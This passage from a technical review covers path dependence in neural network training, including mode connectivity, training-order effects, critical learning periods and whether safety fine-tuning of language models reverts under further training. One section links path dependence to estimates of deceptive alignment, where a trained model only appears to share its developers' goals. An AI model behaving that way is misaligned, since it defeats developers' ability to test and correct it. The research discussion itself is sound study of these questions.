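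All three removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared only when the layers were far wider than usual, up to 32 times as wide. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier by 67%. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that barriers between ResNet-20s remain large after reordering at normal width and at twice that width. So nobody has shown that separate runs share a basin for the networks people ordinarily train on CIFAR-10.

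Failing to find a reordering that connects two solutions doesn't refute the conjecture, because a ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ equivalent orders, far too many to check. *Git Re-Basin* describes the conjecture as essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. It also constructs solutions by hand that no reordering can connect. The conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD finds, so these don't contradict it, but they show that the connection depends on training as well as architecture.

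The type of network and the learning rate also matter. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the conjecture in fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but evidence against it in convolutional networks, especially at high learning rates. They also found that averaging two sets of random initial weights, after reordering them based on the trained networks, gave a network that performed better than chance without any training. The reordering carried some information about the task into the untrained weights.

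Making networks wider does not always lower the barrier steadily either. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. They found that as the width grows, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### What a barrier after reordering measures

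Two networks with well-matched neurons can still have a loss barrier between them for a reason unrelated to basins. Averaging the networks can reduce how much their neurons' responses vary. If two neurons have responses of equal variance with a correlation of 0.6, the average of their responses has only 80% of that variance. If every layer lost the same share, the tenth layer would keep about 11%. *REPAIR* (2022) documents this collapse in averaged networks, where neurons in deep layers respond almost identically to every input.

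REPAIR rescales the responses of the averaged network to match those of the two original networks. According to Kiss and colleagues, this extended the results of *Git Re-Basin* to networks with batch normalization and those without any normalization. But the rescaling changes the network at the midpoint, so a barrier that disappears only after this correction is not zero by the original definition.

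It is also unclear how much reordering helps at large widths. When Ito and colleagues reordered the neurons in their very wide networks before averaging the networks, the loss of accuracy rose from 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points for VGG-11 and from 2.7 to 5.1 for ResNet-20. These figures are averages of only three pairs and vary a lot, but they show no benefit from reordering. A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they differ only in the order of their neurons.

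Kiss and colleagues found a small effect that depends on alignment. They aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the normal width and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without alignment it fell slightly, and moving towards a random point at the same distance had no effect. So alignment brings corresponding parts of the two networks together, but the partner also contributes something that the first network lacks, since two copies of the same function would gain nothing from each other.

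### Transformers and repeated pretraining

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) sums up the field by noting that straight-line connections between raw weights typically fail, but often appear once one accounts for the model's symmetries. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, reordering neurons is only one of these symmetries. A transformer passes a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. One can rotate this list like a vector in space if every layer's weights compensate. The normalization step between layers depends on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change, so the outputs stay the same.

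In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) combined rotations with reorderings of neurons and of attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. They trained small six-layer vision transformers from separate random weights and pretrained two six-layer versions of GPT-2 on a collection of books. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

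| Alignment | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| By similar responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| By similar weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the learned versions, Theus and colleagues started from the alignment by weights, then trained that alignment to lower the loss near the midpoint between the networks. This training hardly changed the order of neurons and attention heads. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream, so the earlier methods had matched the right parts but got the rotation slightly wrong.

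Training the alignment on the loss is legitimate because reorderings and rotations can't change what either network computes. If one of them removes the barrier, the two solutions have equivalent versions that are linearly connected. But each alignment is fitted to a particular pair of networks, so the result supports the weaker version of the conjecture and leaves the stronger one open.

There is less evidence for language models. Theus and colleagues repeated pretraining only once, with small models, and some barrier remained after alignment. This barrier, a rise of 0.41 in the loss, multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. That is a large loss of quality, though far smaller than the factor of 77 without alignment. It isn't clear whether the remaining barrier reflects a real difference between the two solutions or an imperfect search for the alignment.

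Even complete alignment would not make repeated runs interchangeable. Kiss and colleagues examined published interpolation curves, including some for transformers, and found the same small gains near the ends, which suggests that the aligned networks in those studies had also learned partly different things from the same data.

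## Changing the order of training phases

Reshuffling a dataset changes the order of examples, but every run still sees the same mix throughout. A larger change is to split training into phases with different data and swap their order, so that one network learns task A and then task B, while another learns B and then A. Comparing the two right after the second phase is misleading, because learning the second task overwrites part of what a network learned from the first (catastrophic forgetting), so each network has partly forgotten a different task.

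*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recurrent networks did better on a sequence of four tasks when conflicting tasks alternated than when similar tasks followed one another. Both sequences ended with the same task, but the networks never trained on all four together afterwards, so the result may only show how much each sequence made them forget. A better test adds a long common phase in which both networks train on the same data, so that any difference that remains afterwards is history dependence.

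### A linear model that forgets the order

A linear model with three weights starts at $(0,0,0)$. Task A has the input $(1,0,1)$ and the target 1, so it requires $w_1+w_3=1$. Task B has the input $(1,1,0)$ and the target 1, so it requires $w_1+w_2=1$.

Gradient descent on task A changes $w_1$ and $w_3$ equally and stops at $(0.5,0,0.5)$. Training on task B then adds 0.25 to both $w_1$ and $w_2$, giving $(0.75,0.25,0.5)$. This raises the model's output on task A from 1 to 1.25, so the model has partly forgotten that task. Training on task B first and then task A ends at $(0.75,0.5,0.25)$.

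The order matters because the second task's gradient depends on where the first task left the weights. For one small step on each task with learning rate $\eta$, the two orders differ by about

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B),$$

where $g$ is a task's gradient at the shared starting point and $H$ its Hessian. In the example this difference points along $(0,-1,1)$, as does the difference between the two endpoints. If the two inputs were perpendicular, it would be zero and the order would not matter.

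When both models are then trained on the two tasks together, they end at $(2/3,1/3,1/3)$ regardless of the earlier order. The joint solutions form a line through that point in the direction $(1,-1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to both inputs. Gradient descent on a linear model never moves the weights in such a direction, so neither training order could shift the model along the line. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the difference between the two models' weights shrinks to 1% of its initial value in 4.6 time units.

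A random perturbation can persist through the same joint phase. Adding 0.3 to the first weight moves the model by $(0.1,-0.1,-0.1)$ along the flat direction, and joint training then ends at about $(0.77,0.23,0.23)$. Swapping the tasks moved the weights slightly further, by 0.35, but only in directions that joint training corrects.

### What can preserve the order

Leaving data out of the common phase is one way to make the order matter permanently. Suppose this last phase contains only task B. The model that learned A and then B already solves it and stays at $(0.75,0.25,0.5)$, while the model that learned B and then A moves to $(0.625,0.375,0.25)$. Both models now solve task B exactly, but on task A they output 1.25 and 0.875, respectively. The order of training therefore affects their outputs only on data that the common phase left out.

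If the common phase includes all the data, an effect can last only if training departs from this linear picture in some way. In a deep network, an early task can alter the features that the network uses later, which changes the directions in which later training moves the weights. It can also move the network into a different basin or switch off ReLU neurons, which then receive no gradient. Even in a linear model, Adam can leave a lasting difference because its steps need not be combinations of training inputs.

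### Digits learned in opposite orders

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran the test on MNIST digits with a common phase. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One network trained for ten epochs on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9, and the other trained in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images, 5,000 of each digit, in the same batches and order. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 neurons.

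Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both had at least 97% test accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates, or about 26 passes through the data. Mutlu compared the networks' internal representations using a history score, which is one minus the average CKA of the second convolutional layer and the hidden layer. Identical representations score 0. The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, ranging from 0.103 to 0.212, and disagreed on about 3% of predictions.

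After 10,000 updates, the networks trained in the two orders disagreed on 2.7% of the images, which is close to the maximum for networks this accurate. Their average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so they could disagree on at most 2.9%. If the error rates and the disagreement were measured on the same images, the two networks made almost entirely different mistakes, and their behavior had converged only in overall accuracy.

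Longer common training did not remove the difference. Mutlu continued five newly trained pairs to 50,000 updates, about 128 passes through the data. Their average history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. The score rose in four of the five pairs, which is too few to establish a trend, but it showed no sign of decaying towards zero. Their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average.

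Networks trained in either order had the information needed to tell the digits apart. Mutlu froze the 20 original pairs and trained a new linear classifier on each network's hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the average accuracies for the two orders differed by 0.09 percentage points. With 50 per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate.

In this first experiment, the two early phases used different digits, so they trained different output neurons. To check whether that caused the effect, Mutlu used all ten digits in both phases but rotated the images by 90 degrees in one phase. The common phase mixed upright and rotated digits. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162, so the effect doesn't require the two early phases to use different labels.

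Another control replaced the ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so a neuron with a negative sum still receives a small gradient. At 10,000 updates, both kinds of network scored about 0.13. By 50,000, the score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and it was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs. The rank test Mutlu used gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. Disagreement fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Inactive neurons may therefore help preserve the effects of early training, but they can't be the only cause, since most of the difference remained.

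These experiments include no pairs of networks trained with the same task order but different batches. Kwok and colleagues found that even a tiny perturbation near the start of training can send twin networks to different basins, so twenty epochs of differently shuffled batches might produce a similar history score without any change in task order. One order did slightly better in the test with 50 labelled images, which is some evidence that the order itself matters, but the difference was not statistically significant at the other three sample sizes.

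Mutlu also trained without weight decay, so nothing steadily removed differences along flat directions. With a typical weight decay of 0.0005 and Mutlu's other settings, the direct contribution of the weights from before the common phase would have shrunk by a factor of more than 200,000 over 50,000 updates. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether the difference lies along flat directions or between basins. Mutlu tested only one small architecture on MNIST and does not claim that the difference is permanent or that large networks would show it.

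### History that the outputs do not show

Mutlu's networks gave partly different answers, but two networks can still differ because of their earlier training even when their outputs agree, as Ger and Barak (2026) show in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*. They studied recurrent networks described by four lists of numbers: one for the input weights, one for the output weights and two whose products give all the connections between neurons. If the neurons are linear, the output depends on only four numbers, each an overlap (a scaled dot product) between two of the lists. Six other quantities, including the lists' lengths as vectors, don't affect the output or the loss, but they influence how gradient descent changes the first four.

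Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B and then on A again. Under plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, all ten quantities describing the network returned to the values they had after the first round of task A, including the six that the loss doesn't depend on. Gradient descent conserves certain combinations of the weights, which link those six quantities to the four that the loss does depend on.

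As the learning rate approaches zero, gradient descent on the two-weight model with output $w_1w_2$ leaves $w_1^2-w_2^2$ unchanged, whatever the target is. If the weights start at $(2,0.5)$, which solves the task for a target of 1, training with a target of 2 moves them to about $(2.15,0.93)$, and training with a target of 1 again brings them back to $(2,0.5)$. So a model can return to its original weights after training on a different target, even if its output is nonlinear in those weights.

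Label noise breaks the conservation law. When Ger and Barak added label noise, the visible quantities stayed almost unchanged while the hidden ones drifted. The same happens in the two-weight model, where label noise moves the weights along the curve of solutions towards $(1,1)$. Training with Adam also broke the law.

With nonlinear neurons, three of the six hidden quantities start to affect the output, and the conservation law no longer holds. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of such networks, with identical starting values within each pair. One network in each pair learned to remember the sign of the latest input pulse, and the other learned to add up its inputs. Both then learned to imitate the same third network.

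A simple classifier could identify which task a network had learned first from the remaining hidden quantities, even after Ger and Barak added a little noise to them. When they added the same noise to the visible quantities, its accuracy fell to chance. Without noise, the classifier could also identify the first task from the visible quantities, but only from tiny differences that remained because training had not fully converged. These simulations tracked the ten quantities instead of all the weights. For nonlinear networks, this is an approximation that works best when the network is large and the learning rate is small.

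Two networks can have identical outputs and internal activity and still respond differently to further training. Ger and Barak built two such linear networks with different hidden quantities. Adding noise to the inputs did not distinguish them, but when both began to learn a new task, only one network's loss stalled for a while.

### Warm starting

A common case of phased training is updating a model as new data arrive. Continuing from the existing model's weights is called warm starting, and it seems less wasteful than starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training a model on half of a dataset until it converged and then on all of it. They compared the result with training on all the data from random weights. These are the accuracies on unseen CIFAR-10 images.

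| Model and optimizer | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as the others but were less accurate on new images. Both halves of the data came from the same distribution, so a change in the kind of data can't explain the difference. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. A few epochs on half of the data were enough to lower a ResNet's final accuracy.

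Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. In those runs, the final weights had little correlation with the warm start, so the networks had apparently retained little from the first phase. Penalties on large weights improved accuracy but did not close the gap.

Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies every weight by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 and adds a little noise before each new round of training:

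$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\text{noise}.$$

In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no constant terms or normalization, scaling all the weights by a positive factor $\lambda$ multiplies the output scores by $\lambda^L$. With three layers and $\lambda=0.6$, the scores fall to about 22% of their original size. The highest score still belongs to the same class, so the network makes the same predictions, but with less confidence.

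Before shrinking, the network already fits the old images confidently, so they produce almost no gradient and the new images dominate training. Shrinking the weights lowers the network's confidence, which raises the loss on the old images so that they contribute to the gradient again. In an experiment that added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per round, shrink-and-perturb with $\lambda=0.6$ matched the accuracy of training from random weights and took much less time.

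Adding noise without shrinking the weights worked less well. Enough noise to balance the gradients also damaged what the network had learned, lengthened training and did not fully close the gap. A large random perturbation is therefore not a reliable way to remove the effects of a network's earlier training. Shrinking also acts on flat directions, as strong weight decay does. At $\lambda=0.6$, nine rounds of shrinking reduce the direct contribution of the old weights to about 1%.

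### Critical learning periods

Early training on poor data can also do lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) took this idea in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* from biology, where an eye defect early in life can permanently impair vision even if surgeons later correct it. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 images that they had blurred by shrinking each one from 32 to 8 pixels across and enlarging it again. After a certain number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160.

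Networks trained on blurred images for the first 40 to 60 epochs and then on sharp ones were much less accurate than networks trained only on sharp images, with up to three times as many errors. Blurring the images for just 40 epochs did the most damage when the blur began around epoch 30, while accuracy was normally still rising fast, and little or none when it began late in training.

The lasting damage depended on the type of defect as well as its timing. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused none. Replacing the images with pure noise did some harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues argue that blurring does more harm because it trains the network to represent images without fine detail, while noise contains no information about real images.

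The Fisher information measures how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights, and it approximates the curvature of the loss. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed the same pattern. In a network trained on blurred images, the last layer had the strongest influence on the output. If the images became sharp early enough, influence moved back to the middle layers, but after a late switch it stayed in the last layer.

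Part of this apparent permanence comes from the learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 100 epochs on degraded images, the learning rate is down to about 0.005 when the network starts on clean ones. If training is measured as learning rate multiplied by steps, the network then gets only about 5% as much clean training as one that sees clean images from the start.

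Pawlak found that resetting the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch greatly reduced the damage from degraded images. Without the reset, warm starting on 1,000 images left a larger gap than degraded images did, but the reset closed it completely. Higher restart values gave better recovery. Achille and colleagues had also found critical periods with a constant learning rate, so the falling rate can't be the whole cause. However, a constant rate can also be too low to undo early learning.

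Pawlak measured accuracy but did not compare the recovered networks' weights or representations with those of networks trained only on clean images. Good overall accuracy can also hide lasting damage. When Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes during the early phase, the final networks often mistook images of other classes for images of the degraded classes. Pawlak adds that resetting the learning rate helps less in this case.

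Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods without falling learning rates or ReLU neurons. In one experiment, two chains of linear layers received the same input and added their outputs. When learning in one chain was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. By the time the block ended, the combined output was already correct, so there was no error left to train the blocked chain. A block late in training had almost no effect, because both chains had already learned their share of the features. The full network computed the same function in every case, and only how the features were divided between the chains depended on when the block occurred.

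In their other experiment, Kleinman and colleagues tested a network on data left out of its training. The network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table with a simple structure (rank 5) from 2,000 known entries. They first trained it on a more complicated table (rank 10), then switched to the simple one for 30,000 epochs. With two or three layers, long training on the first table made the network worse at predicting the unknown entries of the second. Starting with an equally simple or simpler table did no harm.

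A single-layer network predicted the unknown entries equally poorly with or without the first phase, because training never changed its values for them. The first phase also made no difference to the three-layer network when at least 3,000 entries were known. A rank-5 table of this size has only 975 independent numbers, but many tables of higher rank can also fit 2,000 known entries, and the first phase determined which of these the network learned.

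More data doesn't always help in nonlinear networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a network with two image inputs, one of which was blurred early in training. Even after later training on many pairs of sharp images, the network did not combine the inputs as well as one whose inputs were never blurred.

### What the optimizer carries over

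When two training runs share a later phase, earlier training can affect that phase only through the state the training program keeps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys this state, which includes the weights, momentum, Adam's running averages, averaged copies of the weights, the position in the data order and any stored examples. If all of these are identical in both runs and the hardware computes deterministically, the rest of the shared phase will be identical too, even if the earlier training differed.

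Momentum is a running sum of past gradients that the optimizer uses in place of the latest gradient alone. At each step it multiplies the old sum by a factor $\beta$ and adds the new gradient, so the influence of an old gradient halves every

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\beta}$$

steps. With $\beta=0.9$, the usual value for momentum, that is about 7 steps. Adam's average of squared gradients normally uses 0.999, which gives 693 steps. Both are short compared with a phase of 10,000 steps.

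But momentum left over from the previous phase can permanently change which minimum training reaches, even though the old gradients soon fade from it. Take the one-weight loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, with minima at −1 and 1, and suppose a new phase starts at $w=-0.1$ with a learning rate of 0.05. If the experimenter resets the momentum to zero, the weight goes to −1. If the momentum is still −1 from the previous phase, it carries the weight past zero within three steps, and training ends at 1.

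Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend testing for such effects by copying a run at the boundary between phases, resetting one kind of stored state in the copy, and continuing both runs with the same data. Any differences that remain after experimenters control all the stored state must come from the weights.

Mutlu reset the momentum before the common phase, and Ash and Adams reset the Adam optimizer's averages at the start of each round in their experiment with batches of new images. The effects of earlier training persisted in both experiments, so the weights carried them. Batch normalization can also carry such effects, because it keeps running averages of the neurons' responses for use at test time. If these averages are out of date, a network can perform badly even though its weights are good, so experimenters should recompute them before comparing networks with different training histories.

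### A preference-training experiment with unequal paths

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for history dependence in Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Pollanen trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO has a setting $\beta$, unrelated to the momentum factor, in a term that compares the trained model with the original. Pollanen treats a higher $\beta$ as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. In the usual derivation of DPO, however, a higher $\beta$ means a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, so Pollanen's interpretation is open to question.

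One group of models trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$. The other trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$ and then for 200 at $\beta=0.01$. Pollanen scored each model by how much more probability it gave to correct answers than to wrong ones. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Type of question | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
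| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the model doesn't return to its earlier state when the setting does. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and longer training could have lowered the scores by itself. In a separate single run, the logic score after 200 steps at 0.02 was −0.02. The next 200 steps at 0.01 may therefore have lowered the score further, not just failed to restore it.

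Training a group for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the effect of the earlier setting from the effect of longer training. The test also has only nine questions, with three on logic, four on format and two on false claims. The experiment shows that two training schedules with the same final setting gave different models, which is a much weaker result than a failure to recover after a long common phase.

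### The debate over path dependence

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, discuss these questions as "path dependence". According to *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, Evan Hubinger considered both high and low path dependence when estimating how likely training is to produce a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) then described what each would imply.

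With maximum path dependence, the mechanisms that a network happens to learn early differ between runs, last until the end of training and determine how the final network behaves. Runs end up alike when path dependence is at its minimum, because the order of learning doesn't matter and later mechanisms often replace earlier ones. If early properties last, developers can test a model for unwanted goals halfway through training and expect the result to hold. They could also change the outcome by intervening early, but two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get very different models. Hebbar and Hubinger did not argue for either extreme.

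One possibility they describe is that networks fall into a few stable clusters. In that case, they write, training after a small perturbation will bring the weights back to the centre of the original valley, but a large enough perturbation will move the network over a ridge into another valley, where it will stay. The effect of a perturbation would then either fade almost completely or last in full.

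The experiments support this picture for which basin a network ends in, but not for where its weights end within that basin. Liao and Poggio's retrained copies apparently shared a basin but ended at different points in it. When Ann Huang and colleagues displaced memory networks and resumed training, the networks kept their altered representations. Training can remove the part of a displacement along steep directions and leave the part along flat ones, so a displacement can fade partially instead of fading completely or crossing a ridge.

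The evidence suggests that the various kinds of path dependence do not all go together. Mutlu's pairs reached nearly the same accuracy but kept different representations and made different mistakes. In Ger and Barak's simulations, the quantities that determined the output converged, while others still depended on the first task. Hebbar and Hubinger had suspected that the kinds are correlated, so that one general factor might describe them all. These results better fit a reply to their post, which proposed that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for specific representations and behaviors.

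Some commenters disagreed about what should count as path dependence. One would have bet that most current architectures show almost none, because training results are so repeatable. Another answered that training can be repeatable under random variation and still be sensitive to deliberate changes, and gave the example of a small network trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then for at least 5,000 without it. Its decision boundary stayed different from that of a network that never had the penalty.

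The commenter argued that a simple intervention could produce such a result even if only one random start in $10^{15}$ led to it. The first commenter accepted that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, since ordinary runs would almost never take that route. The critical-period experiments study deliberate changes of this kind. Reshuffling the data would never blur every image for 60 epochs, so the damage the blurring causes doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary runs reach similar accuracy.

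Another reply argued that some training procedures are path dependent and others are not. Pawlak's results support this, since resetting the learning rate recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. The same reply noted that low path dependence is much harder to demonstrate than high, because it requires two networks to be equivalent on practically all inputs. One lasting difference is enough to demonstrate high path dependence. But attributing that difference to the order of training also requires showing that it is larger than the difference between runs with the same order. Mutlu's experiments lack this comparison.

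Kirk (2023) argued in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning large language models is probably path dependent. Kirk reasoned that smaller models produce similar fine-tuned versions when their pretraining has nearly converged, and that the largest models stop pretraining far from convergence. Later results from Kwok and colleagues give mixed support to the first claim. Longer pretraining made the outcome of fine-tuning more stable for ResNet-50 but less stable for the language model OLMo-1B, so being far from convergence doesn't reliably indicate that fine-tuning will be path dependent.

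## Whether fine-tuned language models drift back to earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning also displaces a model's weights, but the training data determine the direction. Developers use it in alignment training, for example to make a language model refuse harmful requests. Further training on other data can bring the earlier behaviour back. Most of the experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the weights also returned to their old minimum. One study measured both and found that behaviour can return while the weights stay displaced.

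### Elasticity and the compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a fine-tuned model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour elasticity. They formally define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using much less data than the fine-tuning did, can bring it back to within a fixed distance of the original model. This distance compares how well the two models predict text, so even a perfectly elastic model would return to its original outputs but not necessarily to its original weights.

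Elasticity has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original output distribution. Rebound means that the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it reverts when trained in the opposite direction.

The theory behind this starts from data compression. A model that gives the next token probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the loss on a text amounts to compressing it. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of limited capacity that encodes the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small new dataset together. Its probabilities are averages over the three, weighted by size. If the pretraining set is $k$ times larger than the alignment set, they derive that new data change the compression of the alignment data about $k$ times faster. They compare the datasets to springs in series:

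$$F\propto|\mathcal D_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $|\mathcal D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the change in KL divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. The same force stretches the alignment spring 1,000 times further if there are 1,000 times more pretraining data.

But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once. In practice, the pretraining data contribute nothing to the gradient during fine-tuning. Suppose the pretraining loss is lowest at $w=0$, the alignment loss is lowest at $w=1$, and there are 1,000 times more pretraining data. Joint training ends at about $w=0.001$, while pretraining followed by fine-tuning ends at $w=1$. Further training on data whose loss doesn't change with $w$ leaves the model there. A large pretraining set can pull a model back only through something the weights retain from pretraining,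 and the theorem doesn't describe that effect.

The sign of the result also conflicts with Ji and colleagues' interpretation of it. They define the normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but they interpret the increase they derive as worse compression.

### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

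The lower loss doesn't prove that going backwards is easier, because training loss is the sum of the responses' entropy (their unpredictability) and the model's divergence from them. If earlier checkpoints produce more predictable text, training on their responses gives a lower loss even when both directions are equally easy. Subtracting the entropy from the loss would remove this problem.

Researchers tested for rebound by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe conversations in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer.

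The faster fall is weak evidence by itself, because a score that falls in proportion to its distance from a shared target also falls faster from a higher start. But if both scores fell this way, the one that started higher would never drop below the other, so the crossing suggests that the models differed in some way that their scores did not capture. The difference could be a pull towards pretrained behaviour. It could also be practice, because a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has learned more about film reviews in general and may learn to write unfavourable ones sooner.

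Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, scores fell faster at first and more slowly later in the larger models. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, over a range of 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. The effect also appeared in a model with 72 billion weights, when the second stage used DPO, and when the negative examples came first. Larger and longer-trained models may need fewer examples to learn anything new, which would produce similar curves. Longer pretraining also makes models more sensitive to random noise, which does not push them towards any particular behaviour.

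Behaviour that a model learns in pretraining can outlast later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models with 6.9 billion weights received extra pretraining text about AI systems behaving well, and the effects persisted through further benign training. This fits the idea that models tend to keep their pretrained behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a model returns to that behaviour after losing it.

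### A rebound force that does not depend on the old weights

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the reversion in newer models and split the change in behaviour into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current outputs. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest case, each response is a single token and training adjusts each token's logit independently. One small step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $S$ by

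$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i(q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i}_{\text{driving}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i(q_i^+)^2+(1-S)\sum_i(q_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound}}\Big].$$

Here $p$ gives the frequencies of responses in the training data, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ give the model's probabilities within the aligned and unaligned responses. The sums of squares are large when a model puts most of its probability on a few responses.

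Suppose $S=0.9$ and there are ten equally likely unaligned responses. The rebound term is $-0.9+0.01=-0.89$ with a single aligned response, but only $-0.08$ with ten equally likely ones. Alignment training on varied responses should therefore be harder to reverse.

Neither force's formula includes the pretrained weights or behaviour. If aligned and unaligned responses are equally concentrated, the rebound force is zero at $S=0.5$, whatever the model did before fine-tuning. If the model trains on its own outputs, the two forces cancel. The rebound force is the part of the ordinary gradient that lowers whatever probabilities the model currently assigns, so such a rebound is not evidence of attraction to an old minimum.

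When Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B were trained in one direction and then in the opposite one, their scores quickly returned to baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice also recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. In all these cases, though, the second dataset trained the models towards their earlier behaviour.

Huang, Chen and Dong tried to remove that reward by using Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, for the second stage. They had first trained the models on safe responses, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on less varied responses lost their safety faster, as the theory predicts.

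Alpaca isn't a neutral choice for the second stage, though, because every model had already been trained on it before the safety training. Training on it also teaches models to answer requests, which directly opposes a habit of giving one fixed refusal.

The first stage may also have changed the weights very little. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0000005, 1,024 steps move a typical weight by at most about 0.0005, a tenth of the random noise that Gan and Isola added to their models. A small weight change in a well-chosen direction can still have a large effect on behaviour, since the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses. Increasing the log odds of a refusal by only 4.4 raises its probability from 10% to 90%. An equally small weight change in the opposite direction could reverse the effect, even if the model had no tendency to return to its old weights.

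### What a restored score can hide

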